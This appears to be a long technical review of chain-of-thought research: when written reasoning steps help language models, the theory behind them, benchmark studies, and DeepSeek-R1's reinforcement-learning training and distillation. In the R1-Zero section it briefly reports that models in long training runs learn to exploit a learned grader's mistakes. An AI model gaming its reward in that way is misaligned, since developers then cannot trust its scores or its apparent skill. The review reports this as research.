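Finally, Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned six models with at most 355 million parameters on 1,800 example proofs, a tenth of which they kept for validation. The models then scored above 90% on the four easier rules without any examples in the prompt. All six had already scored above 95% on three of those rules before fine-tuning when the prompt included examples, so the main benefit on those three was that the models no longer needed them.

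Results on the harder rules were erratic. The table shows accuracy before fine-tuning, with worked examples in the prompt, and after it, without them.

| Model | By cases, before | By cases, after | By contradiction, before | By contradiction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 19 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, instruction-tuned | 13 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| OpenELM-270M | 41 | 66 | 3 | 46 |
| OpenELM-270M, instruction-tuned | 30 | 4 | 11 | 12 |

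The two smallest GPT-2 models stayed at 0% on proof by cases. Hsiao and Dutta concluded that fine-tuning works for short proofs but works poorly for long ones. But OpenELM-270M reached 46% on proof by contradiction, about twice the score of the instruction-tuned StableLM 2, which has six times as many parameters. StableLM 2 was given only eight examples of the rule, so the comparison favours OpenELM. Still, OpenELM's score shows that a model with far fewer than 1.6 billion parameters can write many of these longer proofs correctly. The instruction-tuned OpenELM of the same size, fine-tuned on the same data, hardly improved on proof by contradiction and got much worse at proof by cases. The number of parameters cannot explain this difference between the two OpenELM models.

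## 2024 to 2026: which tasks gain from written steps

A model's size and training affect whether it can write useful steps, but the gain also depends on the task. In 2022, steps raised scores far more on long word problems than on one-step problems or everyday knowledge questions. Researchers later worked out a mathematical reason for this and measured the gain on many more tasks.

### How writing adds calculation

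Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer processes every token at the same time and passes its results to the next. A transformer can therefore do many operations at once, but it has trouble with long calculations in which each operation needs the result of the one before. As Nye and colleagues had pointed out, it has to spread those operations over a fixed number of layers. Writing a token gets around this limit because the first layer can then read, on the next run, a result that only the last layer had reached before.

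Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this explanation into a theorem. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The number of gates measures how much calculation a problem takes. If n is the length of the input and T(n) is a polynomial, such as n or n², then

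SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. The right side is the set that transformers can solve by writing about T(n) tokens before the answer. These transformers have a fixed number of layers and store each number with a fixed number of digits. The list of numbers representing each token grows only with the logarithm of n.

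The proof shows how to build such a transformer. Suppose a circuit has two inputs and two gates. Gate 3 reverses input 1, and gate 4 is an AND of input 2 and gate 3. The transformer stores this list of gates in its position embeddings, the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. If input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the transformer looks up input 1, reverses it and writes 1. On the next run it looks up input 2 and the 1 it has just written, combines them and writes the answer, 1. Each gate takes one token, no matter how many gates depend on one another.

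Without written steps, the same kind of transformer can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can. Such a circuit would have to be impractically large to tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

A few steps don't help either. A chain of T bits has 2^T possible versions, so if T grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a shallow circuit can try them all at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concluded that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds more on sequential problems.

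The theorem also helps explain why LaMDA gained nothing from writing dots in 2022. The dots gave it more tokens but carried no intermediate results back to the first layer.

The theorem proves that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, and the parameters may differ for each input length. It concerns what happens as inputs grow, so it can't predict how many steps a short word problem needs. The advantage over direct answering is proven for transformers with fixed precision, which resemble real ones. For transformers whose precision grows with the input, the advantage depends on an unproven assumption that most complexity theorists believe.

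Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four artificial tasks. In one, the model had to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote out steps solved this task well, while those that didn't were usually about 20% accurate, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

Training on steps also gives a model more information about the task, which could have explained the difference. To check, researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results at the corresponding input tokens, but these models could not write the results down and read them back. They still failed at the rearrangements. They did better on adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, which a transformer can do largely in parallel. This supports the explanation, although the models were tiny and each had only one task.

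### A hundred papers and fourteen models

If written steps help mainly by adding sequential calculation, they should help with mathematics and formal logic but do little for questions that depend on remembering a fact. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction more broadly than any earlier study.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" begins with a review of 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, 110 of which compared chains of thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chains of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9%, compared with a rise from 56.1% to 56.8% in all other categories.

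Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets with zero-shot prompts. Eight of the models were open-weight: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3 Small, and Qwen 2 7B and 72B. The six closed models were versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude. The table gives averages calculated from their results for each model. "Soft reasoning" covers tasks that combine everyday knowledge with inference from long texts, such as murder mysteries and law-school admission questions.

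| Type of task | Open models, direct | Open models, CoT | CoT gain, open | CoT gain, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.2 | 44.8 | +27.6 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic and logic | 42.2 | 52.2 | +10.0 | +12.0 |
| Knowledge | 69.2 | 72.9 | +3.7 | +4.8 |
| Soft reasoning | 55.2 | 55.6 | +0.4 | +4.2 |
| Commonsense | 69.9 | 71.3 | +1.4 | +0.1 |

Open and closed models gained on mostly the same kinds of tasks. The largest difference between the two groups is in soft reasoning, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about 8 points and account for much of the closed models' average gain.

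The mathematics average understates the gain from written steps because it includes GPQA. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on that benchmark, with or without steps, and guessing gives 25%. Without GPQA, the open models' average gain on mathematics is about 37 points.

The symbolic average is less reliable. On one set of logic puzzles with three possible answers, writing steps raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 8.3% to 47.7%. Most of that gain reflects a problem with its direct answers, which scored far below what guessing would normally give. Mistral 7B's accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 67.3% to 50.3% when it wrote steps.

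Averages also hide differences between similar tasks. All seven open models with scores on the murder mysteries did better with steps, by 3 to 16 points. Seven of the eight open models did worse with steps on another task from the same collection, assigning people to jobs. That loss was partly due to the prompt. When the prompt included one worked example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 89.2% with steps and 63.6% without. With no example, steps had lowered its score by 1.6 points.

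Gains outside mathematics were small, but about a third of the comparisons across the 13 knowledge, commonsense and soft-reasoning datasets showed a statistically significant improvement. Nearly half of these improvements were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Ten of the 14 models improved significantly on StrategyQA, a dataset of questions designed to need several steps.

### What the open models could do without steps

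The zero-shot scores for individual open models show how much they depended on steps in mathematics:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT | MATH, direct | MATH, CoT | CommonsenseQA, direct | CommonsenseQA, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9 | 29.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 54.6 | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2 | 59.2 | 6.1 | 12.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 20.7 | 87.9 | 13.3 | 53.7 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
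| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 85.4 | 13.8 | 47.2 | 74.9 | 68.5 |
| Phi-3 Small | 24.9 | 90.0 | 18.5 | 43.2 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.9 | 89.2 | 19.1 | 45.6 | 80.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.0 | 85.6 | 22.8 | 64.4 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 40.1 | 94.6 | 23.8 | 63.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 |

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B matched PaLM 540B's 2022 score for direct answers with a small fraction of the parameters. When both models wrote out steps, Llama scored 28.5 points higher.

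Larger models also did better without written steps. In both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 families, the large model's direct score on GSM8K was about twice the small model's. Larger models usually have more layers, so they can do more sequential calculation before the first token. But they also store more knowledge and may have memorised more, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the extra layers.

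Contamination can hide some of the gain from CoT, because a model that has memorised an answer can give it without any steps. Sprague and colleagues therefore included GSM8K-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones. Qwen 2 72B scored 13.7% on GSM8K-Hard when answering directly, compared with 40.1% on GSM8K. Harder arithmetic probably accounts for much of the drop, so the difference does not measure memorisation.

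They also checked that direct answers were direct. For every combination of model and dataset, the direct answer began on average within roughly the first 70 characters of the output, while chains of thought usually ran to several hundred characters before the answer.

The 2022 finding that worked examples beat a bare instruction no longer held for many models. Llama 3.1 70B improved on GSM8K from 85.6% with zero-shot CoT to 96.1% with eight examples, but most other open models changed by 3 points or less. Cheng, Pan and colleagues likewise found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that adding worked solutions to the prompt did not improve the mathematical reasoning of the open Qwen2.5 models over zero-shot CoT. The Qwen2.5 models had evidently already learned in training how to lay out a solution.

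### The equals sign

MMLU covers so many subjects that an average gain doesn't show which kinds of questions benefit. Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would predict this, and the best they found was an equals sign in the question or the model's chain of thought. The table shows how many points of each open model's gain came from questions with an equals sign in either place.

| Model | MMLU gain | From questions with "=" | MMLU-Pro gain | From questions with "=" |
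|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Phi-3 Small | 3.1 | 1.5 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 3.5 | 2.4 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

On MMLU, 94% of Llama 3.1 70B's gain from written steps came from the 10.6% of questions with an equals sign. Its accuracy rose by about 17 points on those questions and barely changed on the rest. Qwen 2 7B did slightly worse with written steps on questions without an equals sign.

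The paper's headline figure of 95% is the largest share of any model's MMLU gain that came from questions with an equals sign. The share was 53% for Llama 3.1 8B and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. Writing first may have helped Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, settle on an option, as it may have helped UL2 in 2022, but the study did not test that. The pattern is more consistent on MMLU-Pro, where about 40% of questions involve an equals sign and these account for at least half of every model's gain.

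With chain-of-thought, Llama 3.1 8B's score on elementary mathematics in MMLU rose from 46.8% to 88.4%. Llama 3.1 70B's score on the business questions in MMLU-Pro also rose, from 44.0% to 67.8%. Sprague and colleagues found that many of those business questions involve calculations with money.

Users can't rely on the equals sign to decide in advance whether to ask for steps, because it may appear only in the chain of thought. But the result shows that MMLU's small average gain is misleading, because most questions gain little or nothing while a small group of calculations can gain a lot.

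### Planning and calculating

A worked solution does two things. It sets out which calculations to do, and it does them. To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models write a short Python program for each GSM8K problem as a plan. A model then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the program in steps, or left it to a computer to run. These are the results for the two Llama 3.1 models:

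| Method | GSM8K, 8B | GSM8K, 70B | GSM8K-Hard, 8B | GSM8K-Hard, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20.1 | 39.1 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| Program, then immediate answer | 19.6 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| Program, then steps | 78.7 | 94.7 | 32.4 | 49.7 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.4 | 96.1 | 32.4 | 47.8 |
| Program run by a computer | 80.3 | 94.4 | 57.9 | 68.0 |

Writing a plan made almost no difference by itself. The 8-billion-parameter model could write programs that solved 80% of the GSM8K problems when a computer ran them, but when it had to answer immediately after writing a program, it did no better than with no program. Its accuracy rose only when it wrote out the intermediate results. This is the best evidence from ordinary benchmark questions for the serial-computation account, because the program already contained the right operations and the model still could not carry them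 out without writing the intermediate results.

On GSM8K-Hard, running the program raised accuracy by 20 to 25 points over an ordinary chain of thought. The models often used the right operations but miscalculated with the larger numbers, as UL2 had with easier ones.

Sprague and colleagues concluded that chains of thought are a "poor (but universal)" substitute for tools that calculate exactly. Their results support "poor" for large numbers and some logic puzzles, but not for the original GSM8K, where both Llama models did slightly better with ordinary chains than with such tools.

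An exact tool, such as a logic solver, helps only if the model can state the problem correctly in the tool's language. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions in ordinary English, the models had to translate each question into formal logic for a solver. The solver could not run 29% of the translations from the 8-billion-parameter model or 17% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Using the solver brought no clear benefit, even when random guesses replaced the missing answers.

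### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

Sprague and colleagues mostly found no gain outside mathematics and logic. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where written steps clearly reduce accuracy. They chose six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words, and tested whether models do too.

Written steps lowered accuracy most clearly on an artificial grammar task. Each question gave the model 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Most models answered 4,400 of these questions.

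| Model | Open or closed | Direct answering | CoT | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | closed | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 60.5 | 58.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |
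| Llama 3 8B | open | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |

The open models lost fewer points, but they also started closer to chance. Llama 3.1 70B started 15.9 points above chance and lost 8.8, while GPT-4o started 37.5 points above chance and lost 23.1. Both lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is between two different models rather than one model with and without CoT. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 of the questions, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for comparison because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning.

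In the second task, the model had to find a previously shown face among five similar ones. All four closed models scored lower with written steps, by 3.0 to 14.4 points. The two open models, versions of InternVL2, scored 3.2 and 2.0 points lower. Both were below chance even without steps because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of steps.

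A third task shows more clearly how written steps can mislead a model. Models had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to learn all ten when it answered directly. With steps it needed 12.5, often reaching the limit of 15, and it typically stayed at eight correct. The steps apparently led it to rely on the feature that worked for eight vehicles and neglect the plates. When explicitly instructed to match plates, it did as well with steps as without. The two Claude models also needed more than twice as many passes with steps. The test included no open models because the ones tried, such as Llama 3.1 70B, could not handle the long conversation.

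Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Llama 3.1 70B improved a lot at judging whether two statements contradicted each other, from 55.6% to 81.6% on one set. The model had seen many logic problems in training, whereas the psychologists who ran the original experiment had chosen people with no training in logic. When choosing the best of four apartments, the model's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% in the hardest version, far below chance. Liu and colleagues report that it often failed to give any answer after its steps. This loss looks more like the unfinished chains of small models in 2022 than like bad reasoning.

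Liu and colleagues selected these tasks because they expected steps to hurt, so the losses are not typical. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from the 378 of Sprague and colleagues, and none had as large an average loss as their own 50 results. Human psychology therefore helped identify tasks where CoT hurts, although its predictions were wrong for about half of the tasks.

These losses don't contradict the theorem about circuits. Extra tokens increase what a model can calculate, but the steps it writes may lead it away from an answer it would otherwise have given.

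### Asking for steps and getting them anyway

By 2025 many instruction-tuned models wrote steps without being asked, which changed what a test of "think step by step" measures. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton School, compared three conditions:

- In the direct condition, the prompt told the model to give only the answer, with no explanation or thinking.
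- In the step-by-step condition, the prompt added "Think step by step."
- In the default condition, the prompt added no instruction about steps and no longer asked for a fixed answer format.

All eight models were closed. Five were ordinary models and three were reasoning models. Each answered every GPQA Diamond question 25 times per condition.

Ordinary models generally scored higher when asked for steps than when answering directly. The average gain was 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 for GPT-4o mini, though the GPT-4o mini gain was not statistically significant. Answers with steps took 35% to 600% longer.

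These gains cast doubt on the GPQA scores in Sprague and colleagues' study, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 25%, the level of guessing, both with and without steps. A model that could only guess on the full GPQA would be unlikely to gain 11.7 points on its Diamond subset. Something in that study's set-up, such as the prompt or the answer extraction, probably lowered the scores.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly all 25 times. By this measure, written steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1 points but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2. A model can improve on average and still do worse on this measure because a single wrong answer in 25 tries disqualifies a question. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, its chance of 25 correct answers in a row is 78% (0.99^25). Writing long chains gives a model more chances to make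 a mistake on questions it would otherwise always get right.

Without special instructions, most of the ordinary models wrote a short chain of thought before answering. Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models for steps had little effect. The instruction had lost value, which explains the report's title, but the steps themselves still helped. Forbidding them could lower a model's accuracy below its default level. For these models, comparing a default answer with a prompted one therefore compares two chains of thought, and a small difference is not evidence of a small CoT gain.

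Adding "Think step by step" to prompts for the reasoning models o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their average scores by +2.9, +3.1 and −3.3 points, respectively, and answers took 20% to 80% longer. These models reason before answering even when prompted directly, so the direct prompt was not a true baseline without steps. Open models that let users switch off reasoning allow a better comparison.

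### When more steps stop helping

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so researchers have also asked whether longer chains are better. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with chain length and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for a marginal gain.

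One explanation is that errors accumulate, as on the ten-step problems discussed earlier. If each step is 95% reliable, all twenty steps in a chain are correct only 36% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which the best chain length fell as models became more capable, presumably because a stronger model can do more in each step. It also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 that found a "sweet spot" in chain length and that the model tended to keep returning to approaches it had already explored.

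The benefit of long chains depends on the task, as it does for short ones. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of everyday reasoning, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some questions about simple physics and the scope of words. In these cases, the model sometimes began with the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people believe, models failed more often when their chains of thought were longer. This may partly be because models write more about harder questions, but limiting the number of thinking tokens also improved accuracy, which suggests that length itself caused some of the failures. The models also tended to look at the answer options first and work backwards from them. They did this less when made to reason before matching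 their conclusion to an option.

### Does the answer depend on the steps?

A gain from writing steps doesn't prove that a model uses their content. Li, Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which worked examples with wrong reasoning still helped, which they take as a sign that the form of a chain matters at least as much as its content.

Researchers often test whether the content of a chain of thought matters by corrupting it. They give the model a question and a finished solution with errors added to some steps, then ask for the answer. If accuracy falls sharply when the last steps are wrong, they usually conclude that those steps were the important ones.

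In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a flaw in this test. Worked solutions in GSM8K and MATH usually end by stating the answer, so corrupting the last part also changes the stated answer, which the model may only be copying.

To separate the two, Garcia tested ten open-weight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A program corrupted one third of each solution at a time, for example by swapping plus and minus signs or adding one to numbers. Corrupting the last third of ordinary GSM8K solutions lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the line stating the answer from the same 300 solutions, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%, an effect 19 times smaller. The effect also shrank about ninefold in a 7-billion-parameter model and again at 14 billion.

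A second experiment tested copying more directly, using solutions with correct reasoning but a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%. The larger models could apparently detect or ignore the contradiction. Training on long chains from DeepSeek-R1 did not protect a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but one model is too few to settle whether such training helps.

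Written steps can still affect accuracy. Garcia also used 60 artificial problems whose solutions gave the important quantities at the start and never stated the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third of these solutions lowered accuracy by 77 points, so the test can detect dependence on earlier steps when the model has no final answer to copy and can't easily solve the problem from the question alone.

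Garcia proposes three checks for future corruption studies. The first is to measure how well a model answers without a chain, since errors in the steps may not affect a model that can already solve the problem. The second is to record where in the chain the answer appears. The third is to corrupt each part of the chain in turn, not only the end.

All these experiments gave the models finished solutions, mostly written by people, which is different from having the models write their own. When Garcia examined models as they wrote their own chains, fewer than 5% of final answers were settled early on. This fits the serial-computation account, in which a model works towards its answer as it writes. A small model may therefore need its own steps to find an answer, but just repeat the last line when given someone else's solution.

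## 2025: open models trained to reason at length

Until 2025, open models mostly learned to write steps by copying short solutions from people or stronger models. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two open-weight models that wrote thousands of tokens before answering a hard problem. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to do this without any solutions to copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero and its more polished successor, R1.

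### Rewards for right answers

The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs only problems with known answers and a program that can check them. For each problem, training goes through four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, each with its own chain of thought. R1-Zero wrote 16.
2. The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
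3. A formula compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. An update to the parameters makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

For answer i in a group of G answers, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight chains for the pencil problem and two of them reach 11. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The rarer the correct answers are, the more each one counts:

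| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets at least one correct answer in a group of 16 only 15% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance this falls to 1.6%. Training can therefore only use problems that the base model already solves sometimes.

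The reward depends only on the final answer, so the lucky chain that reaches 11 by subtracting boxes from pencils would get the same advantage of +1.73 as a correct chain. Its faulty steps would then become more likely. Over many problems, faulty steps should lead to wrong answers more often than right ones, so training probably favours sound steps on average, at least where answers are hard to guess.

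R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. Guo and colleagues did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

### R1-Zero during training

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. Training took 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The training used 101,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000, not counting the training of the base model.

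Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, the model soon solved 90% to 95% of the problems in the three easiest of the five difficulty levels. Accuracy on the hardest level improved the most, from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew steadily longer, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, although no reward depended on length. Longer chains evidently led to more correct answers, so training made them more common. The growth also depended on the maximum length allowed. When the team doubled this limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

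Guo and colleagues counted words that suggest a model is checking itself, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their number rose five- to sevenfold during training. Part of that rise must come from longer answers. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The higher length limit took effect at about the same time and may have contributed to this late increase. In one chain, an intermediate version of the model stopped mid-equation, wrote that it had had an "aha moment", and started again.

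The base model may have picked up some of this behaviour from its training text. According to Guo and colleagues, the text contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether a model needs such examples, they also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training text could not have included o1's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without text from earlier reasoning models.

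### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The accuracies below are for the 2024 AIME.

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long chains, rewritten from R1-Zero's output in a conversational style. Accuracy was 59.0%.
2. Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, raised it to 74.0%.
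3. The team collected about 600,000 chains with correct answers from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned on all of them. Accuracy was 78.1%.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, brought it to 79.8%.

The first result is striking because training on a few thousand chains of thought gave a base model most of the accuracy gain, while R1-Zero had needed millions of attempts to learn to write such chains.

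The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 | 88.5 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 88.8 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 90.8 |

DeepSeek-V3 also writes steps, so these differences show what long, trained chains add to ordinary ones, rather than the gain from using CoT at all. The pattern across tasks resembles that of short chains, with a large improvement on competition mathematics and a small one on MMLU, although MMLU and MATH-500 also had less room for improvement.

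Memorised answers can explain little of the AIME result, because R1 still solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 contest, held after its release.

On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 of its answers used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved its accuracy. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison fits the serial-computation account, since separate short chains cannot build on one another's results.

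Worked examples in the prompt had improved models' accuracy in 2022, but they consistently lowered R1's scores. DeepSeek therefore advises users simply to describe the problem and the answer format they want.

### Copying long chains

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The procedure was the one that Ho and colleagues had used in 2022, next-token training on solutions with correct answers, but the solutions were far longer. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. These are the results, with GPT-4o for comparison:

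| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

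The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored far below it on GPQA, which also requires scientific knowledge. In mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did only slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

Guo and colleagues then asked whether a smaller model could do as well by practising on its own. They put Qwen2.5-32B through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared it with the student of the same size that had copied R1's chains:

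| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Distillation produced the best scores on every benchmark and used far less computing power, not counting the computing power needed to train the teacher. But a student that only copies its teacher has no obvious way to get far beyond it. Guo and colleagues expected reinforcement learning after distillation to raise the students' scores substantially, but left others to test this.

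Small models sometimes learn better from short chains than from long ones. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* measures the "long CoT gap", a student model's accuracy after training on long chains minus its accuracy after training on short ones. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the gap averaged about +15 points across several mathematics tests. For the version with 1.5 billion parameters, it was below −10 points on MATH and on AMC, the contest that precedes AIME.

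The 83.9% that DeepSeek's smallest student scored on MATH-500 does not necessarily contradict this. DeepSeek did not train a student on short chains for comparison, so the score can't show that long chains suited the model better. The student also started from Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training in mathematics, and learned from 800,000 examples. A small model with a weaker start might well learn more from short chains.

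### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Direct reinforcement learning did not work for every base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, neither a 7-billion-parameter model nor a 16-billion-parameter one improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. Guo and colleagues concluded that the method needs a large base model, but their success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that earlier training matters as well as size.

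Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both learned to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

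Qwen and Llama both started with low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60%, while Llama reached about 30%.

To explain the difference, the researchers had GPT-4o mini look for four behaviours in the models' chains:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that fails;
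- setting subgoals;
- working backwards from the target.

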